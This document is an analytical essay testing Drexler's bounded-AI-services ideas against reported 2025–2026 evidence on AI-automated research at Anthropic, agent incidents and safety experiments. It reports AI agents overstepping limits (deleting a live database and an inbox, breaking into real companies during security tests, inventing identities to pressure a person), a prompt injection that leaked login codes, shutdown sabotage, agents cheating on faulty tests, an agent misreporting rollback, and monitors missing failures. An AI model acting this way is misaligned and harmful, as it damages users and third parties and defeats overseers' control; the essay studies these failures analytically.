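The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic measured AI's role in its work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude studied how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI they used. A separate copy of Claude then rated the work on the research group Epoch AI's scale, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy).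 At AL4, the AI does most of a task from high-level instructions and a person only supervises.

An obvious weakness is that Anthropic's own model did the rating. Suppose Claude wrongly rated one in ten collaborative tasks as led by Claude and made no other errors. If 90% of the work was at least collaborative, a true Claude-led share of about 19% would appear as 26%. But the same error rate would have pushed the February figure well above 1%, unless little of the work was collaborative then. So a constant bias can't easily explain the rise if Anthropic used the same method for both months. Staff may also have started recording AI's part in more detail, which would raise the ratings even if the work hadn't changed.

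In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic said it would let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor such figures. That should help, especially if the evaluators rate a sample of the tasks themselves.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have mostly offered forecasts about agents that do AI research. Sam Altman expects OpenAI to have an automated AI researcher by 2028, and in 2025 Demis Hassabis thought one was a few years away. OpenAI reports that 98% of its staff use Codex agents, but this figure doesn't measure how much of the research the agents do.

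### An outside estimate of the speedup

METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff studied internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's findings that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI assistance. On a simple reading, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level.

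The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers therefore can't check the strongest part of the argument.

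However, Anthropic's unpublished estimate was similar. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

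According to Globaia's summary of METR's findings, the speedup came mainly from AI that helped researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers described "signs of life". This is close to the gradual automation Drexler described, in which research speeds up long before machines can do all of it.

### One general tool for hundreds of tasks

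Anthropic's list of 378 detailed task categories supports Drexler's view that AI research consists of many separate tasks. He wrongly expected a different tool for each kind of task. Anthropic uses the same general model to write code, run experiments, review changes and rate how much of the research it leads. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. They divide the labour, but unlike Drexler's specialists, they do not have separately developed skills.

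In one project, agents running on Claude studied whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with each other. The goal was to close the gap between how well the weak supervisor did alone and how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing.

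The project used general agents, not the specialised search program or AGI agent that a reader in 2019 might have expected it to need. The task was bounded, because people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the score had a maximum. Within those limits, the agents had great freedom in how they worked. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized production models, so Anthropic still had to find out separately whether the result was useful.

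Under this arrangement, an important part of the value claim still holds, because a laboratory can automate much of its research without giving an agent an open-ended goal. The claim would be in doubt if agents that also chose the research direction did much better. Anthropic tested a small part of the ability to choose a direction. It found 129 moments in real Claude Code sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model five months earlier.

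Those were moments when the person had chosen badly. On 127 others, when the person's choice was good, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If people choose badly in a share *b* of all moments, the models' suggestions win overall in 0.64*b* + 0.20(1 − *b*) of cases, which is more than half only if *b* exceeds about 68%. Researchers presumably don't go wrong two thirds of the time, so on this evidence they are still better at choosing the next step. The models' advantage is in catching researchers' mistakes, which they can do as advisers.

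### Whether products and development tools remain separate

The part of the separation claim that treats agents as products of AI research, not as tools for doing it, has failed. Anyone can subscribe to Claude Code, and Anthropic's researchers use it to build the models that will run in later versions. OpenAI's staff likewise work with Codex. Developers and customers don't have exactly the same tools, because companies use new models internally before selling them, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But the developers are using a pre-release version of the product, not a different kind of tool.

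The other part of the claim, that products stay fixed while a separate process improves them, has held up much better. Claude does not alter its own parameters when it helps design a training run. The run produces a new model, which the company tests and releases as a fixed version. Programmers have done something similar for decades with compilers, which turn source code into instructions a computer can run. They routinely use one version to build the next without calling the compiler a self-modifying agent.

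Drexler wanted this separation partly so that developers could test a stable product at length before releasing it. Anthropic can still do this, but more of the checking now depends on the same family of models that built the product. An automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes to the company's code, and Anthropic calculated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Claude's website. The reviewer is a useful extra check, but it may miss the same faults that Claude introduced when writing the code. Anthropic raises a more serious version of this problem, in which rare misalignment in today's models compounds as models build their successors.

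People also see very little of what the research agents do. According to IT之家, automatic monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and passes about 50 of the highest priority to human reviewers. Drexler thought people could monitor fast research from outside the development loop. They do, but mostly through other AI systems, so a fault shared by the agents and the monitors could go unnoticed for a long time.

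### Memory and skills written by agents

An agent's behaviour can change even when its model's parameters are fixed, because many agents also follow notes that they keep from earlier jobs. Some also save skills, which are instructions or short programs for a kind of task, and load them when a similar task comes up. Before release, the developer tests the model with these files either empty or supplied by the developer. After months of use, the customer is running a combination of model and files that nobody tested.

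So far, this weakens the case for a stable product only slightly. People can read and edit these files far more easily than a model's billions of parameters. The files can only draw on abilities the model already has, although good instructions may bring out abilities that the release tests missed. The files also usually belong to one user or project, so a mistake in them doesn't affect every customer, as a flaw in the model would.

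The files matter more inside a laboratory. If thousands of research agents shared a growing library of skills, the research system could improve every day without anyone training or releasing a model. Claude also writes most of Anthropic's code, presumably including parts of the scaffold that Claude Code runs in. An agent that edits its own scaffold comes closer to modifying itself than one that keeps notes. Each change still has to pass review before it takes effect, at least under Anthropic's published procedure, so the development process remains separate from the running agent. That separation would fail if agents could change their shared skills or scaffold while working, without review, and those changes accounted for much of the improvement between model releases. A developer could measure how much the changes contribute by comparing an old model's performance with the latest files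 to its performance when first released.

### The route to faster progress

Drexler's report recommended watching the automation of AI research as a leading indicator of faster progress. METR's estimate suggests this was good advice, because progress at Anthropic sped up while people still chose the goals and without any model having to rewrite itself. Anyone waiting for a self-improving agent would not have expected the speedup, which reportedly surprised METR's staff too.

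Because Drexler was wrong about the kind of tool, laboratories that use general agents for research have to rely on permissions and monitoring for some of the protection he expected narrow tools to provide by their nature.

The arrangement could also change quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's automation figures, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation has the same weaknesses as Claude's ratings, and the last tasks to automate may be much harder than the first. If it is right, people will have little left to do in research except choose its goals and decide whether to release the results. Drexler's model allows for almost fully automated research, but it relies on people keeping those two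 jobs.

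## Recording how deployed agents fail

Laboratories and their customers rely on permissions and monitoring to keep general agents within their assigned tasks. Since 2025, these controls have failed publicly often enough to test Drexler's early-warning claim that small failures come before large ones and that developers will study them. The failures also bear on his bounded-goals claim, but only once they are sorted by cause, because most have little to do with the agent's goals.

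### Four causes

An agent can make a plain error, trying to do what the user asked but getting it wrong. It can exceed its task by doing something that its instructions, or the obvious scope of the job, ruled out. It can follow instructions that an outsider has planted in something it reads (prompt injection). The person in charge can also misuse it, in which case the agent may work as designed.

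Of these, only exceeding the limits is evidence about an agent's goals. In a plain error, the agent pursues the user's goal but executes it badly. After a prompt injection it serves the outsider, and in misuse it serves its operator, so an agent with no aims of its own would fail in the same way. An agent that knowingly crosses a limit has put something ahead of its instructions, which might be the task itself, pursued too hard, or a further goal such as avoiding shutdown. A further goal would be much stronger evidence against the bounded-goals claim.

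Telling whether an agent made an error or crossed a limit requires knowing what was in the model's prompt when it acted, which can differ from what the user typed.

### Errors and ignored instructions

In July 2025 Anurag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, and asked it to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but Gemini carried on as if it had worked, and its next commands overwrote the files one after another. Jack Vanlightly, who writes about software, cited the case in asking who cleans up after an agent. Gemini's mistake was a plain error, since it was trying to carry out Gupta's request but didn't check whether the folder command had worked.

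A failure of the always-on assistant OpenClaw in February 2026 looked more like disobedience. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, had let it manage a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. She then connected it to her main inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete but do nothing until she approved. TechBriefly (2026) reported that OpenClaw deleted more than 200 emails. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

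According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, Yue said the agent had lost her instruction during compaction, the shortening of a long history that Codex also performs. If so, an error in the scaffold caused the deletions by removing her instruction from the prompt. This doesn't explain why her commands to stop had no effect, although the software may not have passed new messages to the model until it finished the job. 404 Media's *Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox* reported that Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake". Read-only access to the inbox would have prevented the loss even without the instruction.

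In the best-known case from 2025, an agent broke an explicit limit. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, which meant that nobody, including the agent, was to change the live system. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data by rolling back the database, but he tried anyway and recovered it.

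When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run unauthorised commands and panicked when its queries returned nothing. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation, and this one had just been wrong about the rollback. The deletion crossed a clear limit but didn't help with the task or any other goal an agent might have, so a failure to follow instructions is a more likely explanation than a hidden aim.

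Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. He also promised a refund and a postmortem, according to NDTV.

### Planted instructions and misuse

Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection because the prompt mixes the user's request with whatever the agent has read, and the model has no fully reliable way to tell which parts to obey.

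In August 2025, researchers at Brave, whose browser competes with Perplexity's Comet, published a test in which they asked Comet to summarise a web page with instructions hidden in a reader's comment. Comet followed the instructions, looked up the user's email address and a one-time login code, and posted both in a public reply. It crossed a limit any user would have assumed, but the goal came from the attacker. Nobody suffered any loss, because the researchers had set up the test themselves. They reported that Perplexity's first fix was incomplete and, after publication, that the problem still wasn't fully solved.

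Misuse can do more harm because the operator supplies a harmful goal from the start. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. The operators had told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign. Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the organisations it could identify and worked with the authorities.

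Section 14 of Drexler's report warns that comprehensive services could empower bad actors. Limiting an agent to a bounded task does not prevent harm when the task itself is harmful.

### Models that entered real systems during security tests

The most informative cases of agents exceeding their limits come from pre-release tests, not from products in use. Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, ran "capture the flag" exercises in which a model must retrieve information from a fictional company's systems. Irregular acknowledges in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that a few of its environments unintentionally had internet access. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), a fictional company's name also matched a real internet domain because of human error. Models from four developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, then entered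 the systems of real organisations. The table covers the first three developers.

| Model | What it did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target | It reached several hundred rows of live data and did not stop on recognising that the company was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in a public repository | 15 real systems ran it within about an hour, and the model reached a security company's database |
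| Internal Claude research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application when it couldn't reach its target | It stopped after concluding that the company was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic found the January run in August |
| Gemini, three runs | Entered three companies' protected sites | It stopped on realising that the companies were real, and Google reported no damage |
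| A Meta model | Broke into an outside service | Meta began an investigation |

OpenAI had disclosed a more serious case on 21 July 2026. Its models got out of a sealed test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described the first three Claude cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning the fault lay more in the test's set-up than in the models' aims. The prompt had presented the environment as a simulation without internet access, and Claude repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the systems it found were simulated.

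By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and said it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. It had since re-run the models from points midway through the incidents, with edited evidence. When the edits made it clearer that Mythos 5 was dealing with real systems, the model became more likely to mention possible harm but carried on much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown each piece of evidence without the history, were much more likely to judge that it came from a real system.

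Anthropic concluded that the behaviour came from biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. It found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between copies of Claude and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. Anthropic rated Mythos 5 the most worrying of the three models it studied in depth. Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

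The most encouraging part of the July account had been that the research model stopped by itself. When Anthropic re-ran it, the model continued the attack in most of the new runs, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

Google judged its three cases more leniently. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), the company called them "mistaken identity", and Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, said the model had acted appropriately. Google may be right, since Gemini stopped every time. But Anthropic's first judgement was also fairly lenient, and the company revised it after re-running the models. Similar experiments on Gemini would make Google's judgement more convincing.

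In a statement quoted by CBS News (*Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. The misconfiguration explains how the model reached the internet, but not why it attacked what it found there.

The UK's AI Security Institute reported an incident of its own in August. According to *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026), the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. One invented online identities to pressure a person into approving malicious code. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

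These cases are a problem for Drexler's argument that convergent subgoals, such as acquiring resources, have no value for a bounded task. Each exercise had a clear endpoint, and no developer has reported a model pursuing any goal beyond finishing. Yet Mythos 5 tried and failed to obtain money to pay for something it treated as necessary for the exercise. The argument is wrong about small amounts of money, because even a short task can require some. It still seems right about seeking money without limit, and Mythos 5 stopped looking for money once it found a free alternative.

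A defender can also point out that the tasks were not bounded in Drexler's full sense, because he wanted limits on the scope of action and on side effects as well as on purpose. Anthropic's prompts described the environment but didn't limit where Claude could search. Some of the exercises had no solution within the test environment, and the early version of Opus 4.6 had tried and failed to abort. An agent that can't give up and report that a job is impossible has no way to finish it.

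### Counting incidents

Nobody knows how often deployed agents fail. The public databases collect cases from news reports and social media, so they record only the failures that somebody noticed and wrote about. If people give agents *N* jobs in a year, a fraction *f* of the jobs fail, people notice a fraction *d* of the failures and publicise a fraction *s* of those, the number of reports is

*R* = *N* · *f* · *d* · *s*.

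If reports double while the use of agents grows fivefold, and people notice and publicise failures as readily as before, the failure rate has fallen by 60%. If journalists have instead become twice as likely to cover a failure, the rate has fallen by 80%. A chart of reported incidents would show a steep rise in both cases.

*Incident 1542* is numbered in a single list that covers every kind of AI, from self-driving cars to faked videos, so a rise in the database's total is weak evidence about agents. Entries also differ on basic facts. *Incident 1542* describes an agent that tried to delete Yue's emails, whereas OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that it deleted hundreds of them. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to permanent data loss, although Lemkin got his data back. It also reports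 that the agent invented data to cover up its mistake, which would be important evidence about the agent's aims. But the OECD labels the summary as AI-generated, and the error about data loss is a reason to check its other claims.

Companies have their own reasons to stay silent. The Gemini incidents took place in May. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, quotes Irregular as saying that it notified the laboratories in late July. Google confirmed the incidents only on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had asked about them. Its reason for not disclosing them earlier was that it didn't regard them as misalignment. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* said in its headline that Google had kept the incidents quiet for months. If developers publish only the cases they judge to be misalignment, outsiders can't check that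 judgement.

Victims may not know that anything has happened. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations in its July report before publishing it, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic's search comes closest to providing both a count of incidents and the number of runs searched. The company first reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that had entered real systems, or about one in 23,500. It later searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security, bringing the total to seven runs, or about one in 69 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower, mostly because the wider search included runs where a model had no reason to attack anything. Neither rate measures how often products fail. A rate based only on runs in which a model had an unsolvable task and an open connection would be more useful, and it could be much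 higher.

The seven runs were also unusually long, at 10 to 34 hours of active work each. Rare failures that build up over many steps might not appear in a typical coding agent session, which lasts a few minutes.

Even this count may be too low. The first search missed a batch of transcripts, including the one from January. In the second, a filter passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. When Anthropic tested a separate monitor that reads a model's reasoning, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated. A reviewer from the same family of models could make the same mistake, although the second search found all four known incidents again.

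### Whether developers learned from the warnings

A deleted database in 2025 and a deleted inbox in early 2026 preceded the disclosures of the summer. Anthropic had also described milder forms of both faults in its published assessments of earlier models. Mythos Preview, for example, had recklessly searched for users' login details, and Claude Fable 5 had talked itself into price-fixing in a simulated business. Developers also studied the failures, in Anthropic's case at length. Drexler's forecast that small failures would come first and get attention has held up so far, although no disaster has yet shown whether they resemble the large failure they are supposed to foreshadow.

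The warnings were less useful for prevention. The January run with the early Opus 4.6 used an environment built by the same testing partner as the later ones, and it had the same open connection. If anybody had read that transcript in January, the partner could have closed the connection before the Claude and Gemini incidents of the spring. Anthropic found the transcript in August. The early-warning claim depends on people seeing small failures when they happen, but agents now produce far more records than people can read.

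Several organisations also learned separately that a single safeguard is not enough. Replit's agent ignored a freeze that existed only as an instruction, and seven months later OpenClaw lost an instruction that nothing else enforced. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its security tests had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Replit's remedy, keeping development work away from live data, was standard software practice long before agents existed.

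Anthropic paused its security tests afterwards, then resumed them with a classifier that blocks attempts to leave the test environment, stops the run and alerts a person. It asked outside testers to check that every exercise can be solved, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of statements about the environment, which may be false. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

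Anthropic had been trying to fix its training before the incidents came to light. It suspects that exercises a model can pass only by cheating teach it to push past limits. In February it discarded three days of training after seeing signs of this, and in April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults. But by that spring, Anthropic wrote, it had been producing new environments faster than it could check them, and human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. In this case, development did get ahead of the lessons, even though the company was looking for them.

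*Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, objects more generally that AI companies have not responded meaningfully to the warnings they already have, and that a warning is of little use to people who don't know what to do about it. The first claim is too strong, given Anthropic's pauses and new controls. The second is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic investigated the biased reasoning and couldn't identify a single root cause.

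When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, and only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic sells Opus 5 with safeguards that the test runs lacked, and considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. In Drexler's terms, the company has studied the fault, reduced it and tolerated what remains. Customers therefore rely on the safeguards to catch the remaining failures. Claude Code's automatic checks would have blocked two of the three main incidents.

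## Testing for goals that go beyond the task

The models that broke into real systems during security tests did so to finish an exercise, and their developers found no sign of any goal beyond it. Accidents like these are poor tests of Drexler's bounded-goals claim because nobody designed them to distinguish between motives. In an experiment, researchers can change one thing, such as whether a model expects to be switched off, and see whether its behaviour changes.

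### Bostrom's thesis and Drexler's reply

Bostrom argues in his instrumental convergence thesis that a broad range of intelligent agents would probably pursue five subgoals: staying in existence, keeping their goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. An agent trying to cure a disease and one trying to win at chess could both do more with extra computers, and neither could do anything once switched off.

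Drexler replies that pursuing these subgoals during a bounded task only wastes effort. He thinks developers can remove this waste, and the planning that leads to it, by training for efficiency. He also uses another of Bostrom's ideas, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If so, a superintelligent system can have a goal as small as translating one sentence.

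A simple calculation shows how far this reply goes. Suppose that finishing a task is worth *v*, and that an agent would succeed with probability *p* without acquiring anything extra. Extra resources can raise the probability to 1 at most, so for this task they are worth no more than

(1 − *p*)*v*.

If an agent already has a 0.9 chance of completing its task, extra money or protection from shutdown can raise that chance by at most 0.1. An agent that repeats the task every day for *n* days could gain up to *n* times as much, and the gain has no limit if the task never ends. So Drexler is right that bounded and open-ended goals differ greatly, but an agent can still gain a little on a bounded task.

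The calculation must also include a penalty, *c*, for acquiring the resources. The agent should acquire them only when the gain exceeds *c*. Training that scores only the result sets *c* at zero, so even a tiny gain favours taking more. Minsky's chess player has this problem because more machinery can always improve its chances of playing the best possible game, and its goal includes no penalty for acquiring more. So training will remove waste only if developers measure it, including the burden on other people.

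In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler writes that minimising the use of resources is part of completing an assignment on time and on budget. He agrees that analyses of instrumental convergence are often correct about systems that persistently pursue unbounded goals, and disputes only that high ability requires such goals.

Drexler also allows that whole markets drift towards Bostrom's subgoals, even if no system in them plans to. Companies keep software that is useful and doesn't disrupt its own operation, competition improves the technology, and AI systems acquire resources by selling services, or by theft and fraud. He calls these drifts "tropisms", after the way plants grow towards light, and says that attributing a will to them is like attributing one to the global economy. Market data therefore can't test the claim. Coding agents use far more computing power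 than in 2024, but that doesn't show that any agent is trying to get more.

### Whether long tasks require something like wanting

Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, argued that developers can't build systems that complete long tasks without also getting systems that want things. He uses "wanting" in a purely behavioural sense, meaning that a system keeps steering back towards an outcome past a wide variety of obstacles. Large projects in a messy world keep producing surprises, so a system that can finish them must be good at noticing each new obstacle, getting round it and returning to its target. He warns that an attempt to switch the system off is another such obstacle.

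He adds that a model's goal may not be the one its developers chose. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans came to want good meals, warmth and admiring friends, and they invented birth control. A model might likewise learn a messy mix of aims that merely correlated with success in training.

Soares is convincing about obstacles, and the models in the security tests behaved much as he describes. His warning about shutdown depends on how long an agent keeps the same target. An agent that pursues whatever its current instructions ask for can be stubborn for 30 hours, then stop and take a new target from the next prompt. A reader's review of the post adds that an agent can want both to finish a long job and to act with integrity, as people do, and that integrity can win when the two conflict.

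In Anthropic's simulation of the worst security incident, two newer models took severely harmful actions less often than Mythos 5 did. This is only one scenario, and Anthropic had changed its training in the meantime, but the result suggests that persistence and disregard for limits do not always grow together and that developers can influence the connection between them.

### From useful power to sought power

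Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticises a different step in the argument. An agent might not pursue power even if power would help it achieve its goals, because agents usually have more than one goal. Thorstad writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Even an agent that pursues some power might not pursue enough to disempower humanity, as arguments for catastrophe require.

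Some researchers have tried to close this gap with mathematics. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for most ways of assigning rewards to the states of a simple world, the best policy tends to keep options open, and so to avoid shutdown. Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any of ten states, one of which is shutdown. If the rewards are random, there is a nine in ten chance that the best state is one of the other nine, which all require the agent to stay on.

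Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If 91 of the 100 states are in Dreamland, the best state is there 91% of the time, so by the same reasoning most agents would choose to go there and count sheep. Either adding Dreamland easily prevents power-seeking, or counting states reveals little about what an actual agent wants. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second answer. Developers don't assign rewards at random, so the theorem is weak evidence about the systems they build.

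His evidence about actual models is weaker. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave good moral reasons. But a model can give the right answer in conversation and act differently when a limit prevents it from finishing a job, so experiments have to look at what models do.

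### Three behaviours that can look alike

An agent that disables a shutdown command might be trying to finish its work, earn a good score or stay in existence. How well the bounded-goals claim holds up depends heavily on the reason.

| Behaviour | How to recognise it | Bearing on the bounded-goals claim |
|---|---|---|
| Removing obstacles to finish a task | It ends with the task, or when the instructions clearly rank the limit above the task | Compatible with the claim, though harmful |
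| Seeking reward across tasks | It changes when the model's beliefs about its grader change | Weakens the expectation that training will focus systems on their tasks |
| Seeking power for later use | It continues when it no longer helps with the task, or even harms it | Contradicts the claim if the task is bounded, above all if better training makes it more common |

### Removing obstacles to finish a task

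In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, gave models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it sabotaged it in 7 of 100. Many news reports treated the result as evidence of a survival instinct.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, thought the instructions were unclear because they told the models to complete the problems without saying whether that took priority over allowing the shutdown. When they told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini complied every time. Palisade then tested more models and reported that several, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes interfered with the shutdown even when the instructions explicitly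 forbade it, in one case in 97% of runs.

The clarity of the instructions therefore explains much of the resistance but not all of it. The rest doesn't show a wish to survive, because the shutdown in these tests always interrupted unfinished work. A better test would announce the shutdown after the last problem. An agent that only wanted to finish its work would then have no reason to resist, so resistance would be better evidence that it wanted to continue existing.

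Models also break rules when nobody threatens to switch them off. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. It could submit correct code and fail, report the fault, or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code to satisfy the test. Among agents running on one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when working alone.

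In teams whose members could see each other's earlier submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, before there were any submissions to see. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, evidently because they took a description of how their code would be checked as permission to cheat.

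When the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of agents cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Seeing a cheat probably both suggested that cheating was allowed and showed agents how to do it, since no correct solution passed the test and the cheat's code did.

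Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted were also more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one). This effect largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes (39%), and in the networks all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Even an agent that cheated on both problems may have wanted only to pass each one.

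Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but that number fell to 12 after one warning and to 2 after two warnings.

These results complicate Drexler's argument, in section 20 of his report, that deceptive collusion among AI systems is easy to prevent if the systems are diverse, critics check each other's work, and each system sees only the information its task requires. Vaid's agents had a critic, but cheating spread anyway because the rejected work remained visible. The agents weren't colluding, so the result doesn't refute Drexler, and it supports his advice to limit what each agent sees. But it shows that bad behaviour can spread through a team that shares no bad goal.

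There is strong evidence that agents remove obstacles or bend rules to finish a task. Several groups have produced this behaviour in different models and settings, and it has occurred by accident in real systems. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with a faulty test, so the rates are a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary work. The behaviour doesn't contradict the bounded-goals claim, because the agents pursued only what the task seemed to require.

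### Seeking reward from one task to the next

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. A grader, usually automatic, scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might learn to do what its users want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will score highly. The two are hard to tell apart when the grader rewards what users want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believed. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and the users preferred another, while the other copy's documents reversed the preferences. If *R*₁ is how often the first copy writes in a given style that its grader prefers,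 and *R*₂ is how often the second copy writes in that style when only its users prefer it, then

*R*₁ − *R*₂

is positive if the model sides with the grader and negative if it sides with the users. The researchers needed the contrast because models that learned only one party's preference tended to assume that the others shared it.

They tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or the company's leadership. It identified the right party in most tests, though it often understated loyalty to users. They then applied it to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from the training of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later checkpoints favored the grader more than the earlier ones, whoever the grader's rival was. The increase was clear in two of the four main tests, but smaller and less certain in the other two.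 Preferences changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

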